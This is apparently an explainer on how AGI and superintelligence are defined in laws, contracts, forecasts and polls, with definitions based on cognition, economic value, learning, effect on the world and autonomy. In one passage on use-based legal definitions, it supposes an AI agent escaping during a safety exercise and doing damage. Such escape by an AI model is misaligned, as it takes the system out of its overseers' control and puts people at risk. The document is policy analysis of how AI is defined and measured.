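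The everyday meaning of "superintelligence" may be changing. Cappelletti reports that President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that AI would be renamed "super intelligence". According to Roll Call, he said the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". If the new name caught on, it would cover all AI, including spam filters. The bill's legal effect would stay the same, because a definition in a law overrides ordinary usage, but voters who heard about a "superintelligence ban" might think that Sanders wanted to outlaw all AI.

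The bill has little chance in a Congress with a Republican majority, but Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a UK bill has the same aim. If one country banned systems that match people and the other banned only those that exceed them, a company could develop human-level AI in the second country.

### Laws that count calculations

The European Union and California regulate powerful AI without using the term AGI. Both use compute thresholds, which are legal cut-offs based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 calculations. A computer doing a trillion calculations a second would take more than 300,000 years to reach it.

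*Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay about a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, explains that the drafters wanted requirements only for models that could cause massive harm. Those models are hard to identify directly, so the bill used training compute as a proxy to narrow down which models to cover. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

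The EU's AI Act (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Since "significant generality" is hard to check, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can produce language, or make images or video from text.

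The act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could do large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below it.

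California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly usable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 calculations. Developers must publish safety information when they release one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Some members of the US House are considering a similar approach. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" among the terms the draft defines, but not AGI.

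These laws have a big practical advantage because nobody has to decide whether Astra is AGI to know whether they apply to it. A company can check a precise number against its own records, but outsiders have a harder time. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, that public estimates of the training compute of its Claude models have typically been too high. An official who relied on such estimates could misjudge whether a law applies to a model.

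The bigger weakness is that the threshold becomes outdated, so the law can miss the models its drafters cared about most. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do. A model below that threshold is not a frontier model under California's definition, however capable it is, so SB 53 does not require its developer to publish safety information on release.

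This happens because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose that each year they need only a third as many calculations as the year before. A model that took 2 × 10^26 calculations at first would take about 7 × 10^25 a year later, which is below California's threshold. After three years it would take about 7 × 10^24, and the EU would no longer presume it to be a systemic risk, even though it would be just as capable and therefore just as dangerous.

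Lowering the compute threshold would cover such models again, but it would also cover older, weaker ones that developers trained inefficiently, and create new work for companies whose models pose little risk. Compute still matters a great deal, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but it doesn't reliably indicate a model's ability from one year to the next.

Both laws include a way to make corrections. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act, and it can add individual models on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users. A California state department must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more calculations until a new federal department had staff and rules. Its threshold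 is a tenth of California's, so it would cover some models that SB 53 misses. However, the faster training improves, the more likely a long pause is to miss capable new systems that fall below the threshold.

Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by leaving the technology out of the definition. Adams and colleagues end their handbook with an essay called "When Not to Define AI", and their history of AI law includes an example. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, first proposed in Congress in 2019, deals with automated systems used for important decisions about people. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, lawmakers had to revise definitions based on what AI could do. They didn't have to change this one, because it is based on how a system is used, and a person wrongly refused a loan has the same complaint whether the bank used a language model or a spreadsheet.

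Schuett similarly recommends that lawmakers avoid the term "artificial intelligence" when they set the scope of a law, and instead name the particular techniques, uses or abilities that create the risk. A definition based on use works well for loans and job applications, but poorly for the dangers that worry Sanders, because an AI agent that escapes during a safety exercise can do damage before anyone has used it to decide anything.

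### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI needed several attempts to define AGI in their contract, although a contract definition should be easier to get right than one in a law because it has to satisfy only the parties who sign it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $13 billion in total over the following years. In return, it got rights only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. OpenAI explained on its website that the board of its non-profit parent would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover the AGI system.

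The clause was supposed to keep the most powerful technology under the control of a non-profit with a duty to humanity. But the charter's definition includes no test for AGI, and the board applying it was on one side of the deal. Microsoft could lose access to technology it had paid billions to develop if the board declared AGI early, and the clause would offer no protection if the board never declared it.

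In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Wired reported in June 2025 that under the contract OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own, but that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could claim to have passed the financial test.

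As a definition of AGI, the profit test is too broad, because a system that only chose advertisements could pass if it made enough money, and too narrow, because a machine that did every kind of mental work better than people would fail if OpenAI gave it away. But it was a reasonable choice for the contract. The $100 billion was reportedly the most that OpenAI's early investors were entitled to receive, so the test made sure that they could get their money before they lost their rights. Accountants could check part of the test, but whether a system "could" generate a profit that it hasn't made yet would still be a matter of opinion.

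The companies changed the arrangement on 28 October 2025. In a joint announcement, they said an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This dealt with the conflict of interest, but they did not say who would be on the panel or what definition it would use. The experts would have faced the same questions about tasks and comparison groups that the charter leaves open.

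The same agreement made it less important whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration.

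In April 2026 the companies removed the remaining link to AGI, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded in a history of the clause. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology can do. A date and a sum of money are precise terms that both sides can check without hiring experts on intelligence. When Brockman said five months after the change that he thought Astra had reached AGI, no panel had to meet and Microsoft kept all its rights.

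## How wording changes forecasts and poll answers

The Pentagon's new committee has to plan for AGI, so its members will probably want to know when to expect it. Published forecasts include almost any date from 2027 to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but a good part comes from how people worded the question.

### Two dates from one survey

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports their answers to two questions about when machines would outdo people at everything.

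One question, answered by 1,714 people, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, answered by 774 people, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

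AI Impacts had asked both questions before. The years below are those by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found that the average reached 50% in 2047. That year isn't quite the median answer, though people often call it that.

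The forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be about the same, not 69 years apart, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If a machine can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, it can do the surgeon's job.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the way a question is presented changes people's answers. But respondents may not have seen tasks and occupations as so closely connected. Also, only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may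 well lead people to give a later date, though nobody has tested whether this explains the gap.

The researchers who answered about occupations were probably not more sceptical to begin with, because the survey team assigned its question versions to participants at random. The team also found a large effect without changing the definition. When participants had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, their answers to the task question came out at 17 years away, compared with 34 years when they had to give the chance for particular years. Counting from 2023, that is 2040 or 2057 for the same event.

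An adviser could tell a minister planning pensions either "2047" or "2116" and cite the same survey correctly. A minister who hears the earlier date has to think about people who are already working, while one who hears the later date can leave the matter to a successor. Both forecasts are now more than three years old, so they are better evidence about the effect of wording than about when AGI will arrive.

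### What forecasters are trying to predict

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. They found that forecasters use "AGI" and related terms for at least eight different targets:

- AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level.
- AI that does most human professions at least as well as a typical person.
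- AI that equals the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- AI with the mental range of a well-educated adult, scored on ten separate abilities.
- AI that sets and pursues complex goals without people specifying the methods.
- AI that does all or nearly all of the work of improving AI.
- AI that does scientific research at expert level, from the first idea to the experiment.
- Transformative AI, which forecasters define by its effect on the economy or society.

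Forecasters also have different stages of AGI in mind. A system might first exist inside the company that built it, later go into wide use, and later still change productivity or jobs enough for economists to measure. According to the review, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Better definitions won't remove all of the disagreement, because people who use the same definition and data still predict very different dates.

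The review itself shows how easily definitions get mixed up. The question behind the 2116 estimate told respondents to ignore adoption, but Sarma and colleagues explain that the estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Deployment could have explained the gap if respondents had been asked to consider it, since new technology often takes decades to spread. The review also gives the task question the wording of an older survey, which asked about doing most professions as well as a typical human. That is a far lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. Language models drafted most of the review, and Sarma and colleagues say they checked every reference.

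In the older survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) put the same question to four groups of experts. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people from AGI conferences, 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 both among members of a Greek AI association and among the most cited AI researchers. Since the wording was the same, the difference of up to ten years came from the choice of experts. The median for all four groups combined was 2040. The question in the later AI Impacts survey was about something much harder, so its figure of 2047 doesn't show that experts had become more cautious over the decade.

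### Weak and strong AGI on forecasting sites

Metaculus is a website that combines people's predictions. Each question has resolution rules, which state exactly what has to happen for the question to count as settled. Metaculus has one question on "weakly general" AI and another on "general" AI, usually called weak and strong AGI. In mid-2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for strong AGI.

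The rules for weak AGI include a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The system must also score in the top quarter of students on the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore every room of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For strong AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) requires general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine.

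Lists like these make it possible to settle a question, but they can be a poor match for what readers mean by AGI. The weak system may have no more than nine SAT exams in its training data. A model trained on most of the internet almost certainly exceeds that limit, so it could fail this requirement however good it is at maths. The robotics requirement probably makes the strong date later, although most current definitions of AGI leave out physical work. A system could also meet the strong rules but be unable to run a project for a month, which is part of many office jobs. When a page reports that "forecasters expect AGI in 2030", the date is when they expect a machine to pass this particular set of tests.

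The forecasts also change a great deal while the rules stay the same, so the date a journalist reports can differ by years depending on the month they check. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the median for strong AGI as 2055 in January 2022. By February 2025 at the latest, the Metaculus median was April 2030. The median for Barnett's question was October 2033 in October 2025 and November 2030 by mid-2026. The median for weak AGI barely changed between those two dates, so the gap between weak and strong AGI shrank from six years to three.

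The choice of site also affects the forecast. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus rules for strong AGI, but its users bet on the answer with play money. This small market gave an expected date of 2036. Some of the difference from Metaculus's forecast may come from who took part and when they bet. Manifold's figure is also an average, which a few very late guesses can make later, while Metaculus uses the median.

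### A newer panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has some of the newest expert forecasts, from a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

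The median expert date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. It would be easy to report this as "experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050", but that would be wrong. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. (This is only a rough calculation, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

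The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about AGI indirectly, by having experts predict when more than half of their own panel would agree that it exists. This avoids the need for a test, but it makes the results easy to misread. In 2025 the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. A panelist who expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" doesn't necessarily see a 20% chance of rapid progress. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error involving this kind of framing.

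Even the definition varies somewhat. A footnote in the 2026 results describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In accounting, that would mean outperforming the best accountant in the world, a much higher standard than outperforming nine in ten accountants. The full definition is safer to quote because the institute presents it as the one it gave to respondents.

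### What the public says depends on the question

Polls of the public have the same problem, and respondents usually know less about the terms. In Leo Gao's polls of Americans, 25% thought in mid-2025 that superhuman AI would ever be possible, and 35% did about half a year later. The wording was the same, so the rise must come from a change of opinion or from who happened to answer. With samples of 200 to 500 people, chance alone is unlikely to produce a ten-point rise, although people who answer polls for gift cards may not be typical.

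Gao also asked whether building superintelligent AI would be a good idea. 6% said yes and 75% called it a bad idea. When he asked about AI that improves itself, 12% were in favour and 69% against. Self-improvement got twice as much support, which is odd because many researchers consider it the most likely route to superintelligence. Perhaps "self-improving" sounds more harmless, or respondents expected the improvement to stop at some point. The difference could also be partly chance. With 200 people in each poll, a six-point difference is only just more than random variation would usually produce, though with 500 it would be fairly clear.

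Gao calls all of this "AGI" in his write-up, although he had described something superhuman to his respondents. A reporter could easily turn his result into "only 6% of Americans want AGI". Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked Americans about AGI in 2021 and 2023 and found weak agreement that people should build it. The two surveys were done years apart with different samples, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the label.

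The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives the clearest sign that labels confuse people. The institute asked US adults when three kinds of AI would exist, without defining any of them. The median answers were two years for "artificial general intelligence" and five years for both "human-level artificial intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence". As the terms are most commonly used, the first two mean nearly the same thing, and superintelligence is well beyond both. The respondents seem to have taken "general" to mean something less than human-level, which is a reasonable reading without a definition.

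A randomised experiment is the best way to isolate the effect of a label, because the groups differ only in the words they see. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans, included such a test. Each person saw a randomly chosen statement that either "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. The choice of term made no difference to the answers. But few people object to careful management of anything, and the experiment did not include "AGI" or "superintelligence", which suggest different levels of ability.

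Other parts of a question can matter more. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI down, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to 108%, so the wording or differences in who answered each version must have affected the results. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The same survey found that 63% supported banning AGI "that is smarter than humans", and a headline that omitted the quoted phrase would describe a different ban.

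Different questions can also produce similar results. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", close to Gao's 6%. But Gao asked whether to build superintelligence at all, while the institute, which campaigns for restrictions, asked how fast to develop it. Someone who wanted to build it slowly would count as a supporter only in Gao's poll.

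Changing the subject of a message also has an effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. This is not evidence about labels, because the messages describe different harms and people may care about some harms more than others.

### What to say beside a forecast

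An AGI forecast that doesn't define AGI is hardly worth quoting. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the report's predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade the 2027 prediction, Lee (2026) points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI. Anyone who accepts Greg Brockman's view of GPT-6 Astra could already mark it correct, while someone using the Forecasting Research Institute's definition might have to wait decades.

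An explainer should also date the forecast and warn readers that recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This record is a good reason not to present 2050 as the earliest AGI could arrive, though it covers only short-term progress and doesn't prove that AGI will come sooner than the experts expect.

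A page could describe the expert panel's forecast like this: "In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their middle estimate for when that would happen, if it does, was 2050. They were asked about AI that beats nine in ten professionals at most tasks in every desk job, at up to five times the cost." A one-sentence version should keep the definition and the date of the survey.

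## Choosing what to define AGI by

Definitions of AGI differ partly because they count different things. Hinton counts cognitive tasks, AI Impacts counted tasks in one survey question and occupations in another, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared three of the most cited definitions and concluded that they measure three different quantities. More evidence about a system won't settle an argument between people who are measuring different things, so anyone writing an explainer first has to decide what to measure.

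Most definitions measure cognitive ability, economic work, the capacity to learn or the effect on the world.

### Cognitive ability

Hinton's definition requires AI to be "at least as good as humans" at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to Fast Company Middle East, he prefers to call AGIs that are better than humans "superintelligence", so AI only has to match humans to count as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes a looser wording that Google DeepMind used in 2025: "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes a stricter description from the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

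These definitions make it easy to check an AI's performance on a single task. A tester can give the same tax question to an AI and to ten accountants, remove the names from the answers and ask an examiner to mark them. The tester can do this before the system goes on sale, without knowing how it works inside.

Showing that a system can do "nearly all" cognitive tasks is much harder than showing it can do single tasks, because there is no complete list to test against. Somebody has to pick a sample, and Aguilera Briones points out that the party making the claim often picks it. A company whose model is good at exams and bad at long projects can choose to test it on exams.

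Counting tasks also works badly when lacking one ability makes the others much less useful. An AI office assistant might write, calculate and plan as well as any colleague but forget everything overnight. It might match people on 98 of a hundred short tasks, which most readers would accept as "nearly all". But it couldn't follow up on yesterday's phone call or get to know a customer, and few employers would think it as good as a person. Testers can include tasks that last for weeks, but these are slow and expensive to run.

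### Economic work

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (covered in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018). This definition is stricter than Hinton's because the systems have to beat people, but looser because "most" is less than "nearly all". It also includes paid physical work, such as nursing and bricklaying.

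OpenAI has not kept to this definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on its website, uses a cognitive definition, "generally smarter than humans". Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity but doesn't define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted the new principles as a turn away from AGI and towards questions of power. When journalists asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). A page that gives OpenAI's definition of AGI should therefore name the document it comes from and its date.

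An economic definition has the advantage of measuring something readers care about, whether a machine could do their job. Governments also publish data on occupations, hours and wages that a tester can use. But the charter doesn't specify what "most" should count, and the choice can change whether a system qualifies as AGI.

Suppose a town has 100 workers, all of them clerks, programmers or home carers. An AI does all of the clerks' and programmers' work better than they do, but it can't look after a frail person at home.

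| What "most" counts | Care workers | Clerks | Programmers | Share AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| People employed | 55 | 30 | 15 | 45% |
| Different tasks in the job descriptions | 40 | 10 | 20 | 43% |
| Hours worked a week | 1,375 | 1,200 | 750 | 59% |
| Wages paid a week | $27,500 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 77% |

The AI outperforms people at most of the work if we count occupations, hours or wages, but not if we count people employed or tasks. The task count is the easiest to manipulate, because whoever writes the job descriptions can list "help the client wash" as one task or as five. Wages are harder to manipulate, but they give well-paid work more weight, so in this town an hour of programming counts four times as much as an hour of care.

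Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses paid work as his measure. Fletcher and Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job without revealing that it is an AI and the employer decides to hire it. The threshold is passing for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. Mann calls AI that reaches it "transformative", but the test measures the AI's work, so a tester could run it before the economy had changed.

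Automation also changes which work is valuable. If the town's employers replaced every clerk and programmer, only the care workers would still earn wages. Measured by the wages people still earned, the AI's share would drop from 77% to zero, although the AI would be as good as before. The same thing has happened more slowly with farming. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and machines now do much of that work better than people can, but nobody calls a combine harvester AGI. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI predicts that human work will change again, with people concentrating on setting direction, making trade-offs and "deciding what is worth doing".

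Some forecasters keep the target from moving by defining AGI against the jobs that existed in a particular year. Aguilera Briones cites a threshold of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, counting those AI could do whether or not anyone has adopted it. A fixed list will leave out new occupations, though, and it is hard to show that AI could do a job for years without letting it try.

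The human performance that AI is measured against can also change. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* that professional Go players improved after AI had beaten the best of them. If an accountant with an AI assistant does twice as much work as before, a tester has to decide whether an AI system must beat the accountant alone or the accountant with the assistant.

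Economic definitions handle some cases badly because value is not the same as mental ability, as Aguilera Briones argues. A ticket machine can replace a clerk because it is cheap, even though it can't think as well. Conversely, a parent who spends an evening comparing nurseries does demanding mental work that no one pays for. OpenAI's LifeVal, a test released in November 2026, covers errands like this, as well as dealing with government services and managing money. The headline of a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), calls LifeVal a new standard for AGI. In the statement quoted in the report, OpenAI makes the more modest claim that AGI should help people with the everyday tasks that matter most to them.

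A full test would also have to cover hundreds of occupations. The day after Astra came out, Bauschard (2026) judged in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence did not show that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

### Capacity to learn

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish between AI that can do tasks and AI that can learn to do them. Similarly, an eighteen-year-old who has never repaired a boiler can't do a plumber's job but can learn it. Definitions based on learning are more common among researchers than on public pages, and one of them is a formula.

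Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot or a program. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game or a maze, and it gives rewards for doing well. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what happens. Legg and Hutter then turn this into a score:

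Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter limit it to between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
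- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward stays within the limit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

With only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 3 bits and a harder one with 10, the weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the harder one scores about 0.1. A specialist that earns nothing in the simple environment and 1 in the harder one scores about 0.001, a hundred times less. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, which was superb at chess but useless at everything else, so its universal intelligence was very low. Even a crude program that remembers which actions were rewarded before would score higher.

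Legg and Hutter's weights give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that also fits those four numbers but continues with 58. An intelligent person would try the simple rule first.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and because K is incomputable, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) emphasises. To find K, a computer would have to find the shortest program that describes an environment. Suppose it has found one of 50 bits, while a 40-bit program has been running for a year without finishing. The shorter program might produce the same description tomorrow, or it might run forever. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell which programs will finish, so there is no general way to confirm that 50 bits is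 the minimum. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as unsuitable for testing real agents directly and proposes a version that can be calculated.

Legg and Hutter accept this, because they wanted a definition and not a test. They compare the problem with defining randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the idea properly and then keep improving the tests. This is a good answer for a theorist, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide about a particular system.

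The score has other faults. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. Complexity also depends on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language in which the shortest program is written. Legg and Hutter reply that switching to another reasonable language adds only a small, fixed number of bits. But 20 extra bits would divide an environment's weight by about a million, which could easily change which of two agents scores higher.

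Goldfeder and colleagues object that no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This rules out only a perfect score. A bigger problem for a definition of AGI is that the scale doesn't specify what score would count as AGI. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, and suggest that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning programs.

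François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, measures learning more directly. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks were from the ones it had practised. If two people learn an unfamiliar card game and one plays as well after five games as the other does after 500, the first has learned more efficiently. Chollet argues that skill alone can be a misleading measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

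Defining intelligence by how efficiently a system learns makes it fairly easy to compare learners on a new task, since a tester can count how many examples each one needs. But it is hard to find a task that is new to a model trained on most of the internet. The definition also works poorly for a system that has stopped learning. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) imagines a language model that its developer has frozen so it can never learn again, but that keeps giving correct answers. Ng would still call the model intelligent in the field where it answers correctly, and treats learning as a separate quality. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

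*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) defines AGI as "a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". Such an "artificial scientist" would have to choose which questions to work on, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Unlike Legg and Hutter's score, this definition sets a threshold for counting as AGI.

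Bennett objects that Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's both judge software alone, although a program's success also depends on the machine it runs on and the world it acts in. He adds that any program can score highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, given the right choice of reference machine. His own rule is that one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. So if a machine can do a million things a scientist can't but fails at one thing the scientist can do, the rule ranks neither above the other.

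### Effect on the world

Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and grant-maker, introduced the term "transformative AI". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd paraphrases Karnofsky's definition as AI "capable of causing socioeconomic change of a similar scale to the industrial revolution". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested a more exact test in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, compared with roughly 23 years at about 3%, which is closer to normal.

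Anyone can check Nadella's test with public statistics, without access to the system or an argument about what intelligence is. But they have to wait, because statisticians publish growth figures after the period ends and often revise them. One year of fast growth also proves little. The world economy grew by about 6% in 2021, mainly because it was recovering from the pandemic. Even after several years of fast growth, economists would have to work out how much of it came from AI. Todd's wording lets a system qualify as "capable" of a change it hasn't caused yet, but until the change happens the only evidence is a forecast.

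This is a serious fault if someone has to act on the definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 101 definitions, mentions "ex ante clarity" as a possible requirement for definitions in regulation. This means that officials should be able to tell whether a model meets the definition, ideally before anyone releases or even builds it. A law covering only AI that had already transformed the economy would apply only after the damage or benefit had occurred. Todd similarly complains that the term "transformative AI" doesn't indicate which systems might be transformative.

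Results also depend on things other than the system. If two countries had the same AI but one banned it from hospitals, offices and schools, perhaps only the other would see rapid growth.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system can pursue a goal without a person directing or checking it. It is separate from ability. A thermostat works for years without supervision but can do almost nothing, while an excellent adviser might speak only when asked. Any of the four kinds of definition can include autonomy or leave it out.

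In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre's definitions require more autonomy as ability increases. He doesn't mention autonomy when describing AI at the average human level, which he says most people experience as a clever but limited temporary worker. AI that does most tasks at expert level has "significant but limited autonomy". Full AGI does everything the most capable people do with "no needed help or oversight", including managing complex projects or running a company. He separately describes "tool AI", which supports human decisions and stays under guaranteed control.

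Under this account, a system that gave expert answers to every question but needed a person to approve each step would fall short of full AGI. Lambert disagrees, arguing that the words "artificial general intelligence" refer only to a general level of ability. He also thinks it would be silly if a powerful model became AGI only when a programmer put it in a simple loop that kept prompting it to continue.

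He is right about the loop, but many tasks can't be done without some autonomy. Organising a house renovation takes months of chasing builders, noticing delays and changing plans. A system that needed a person to tell it when to do each of these things wouldn't be doing the task as well as a human project manager. Hinton's definition therefore implicitly requires some autonomy, but it doesn't require anyone to let the system act alone. A company could make its AI ask for permission before every payment without making it any less capable.

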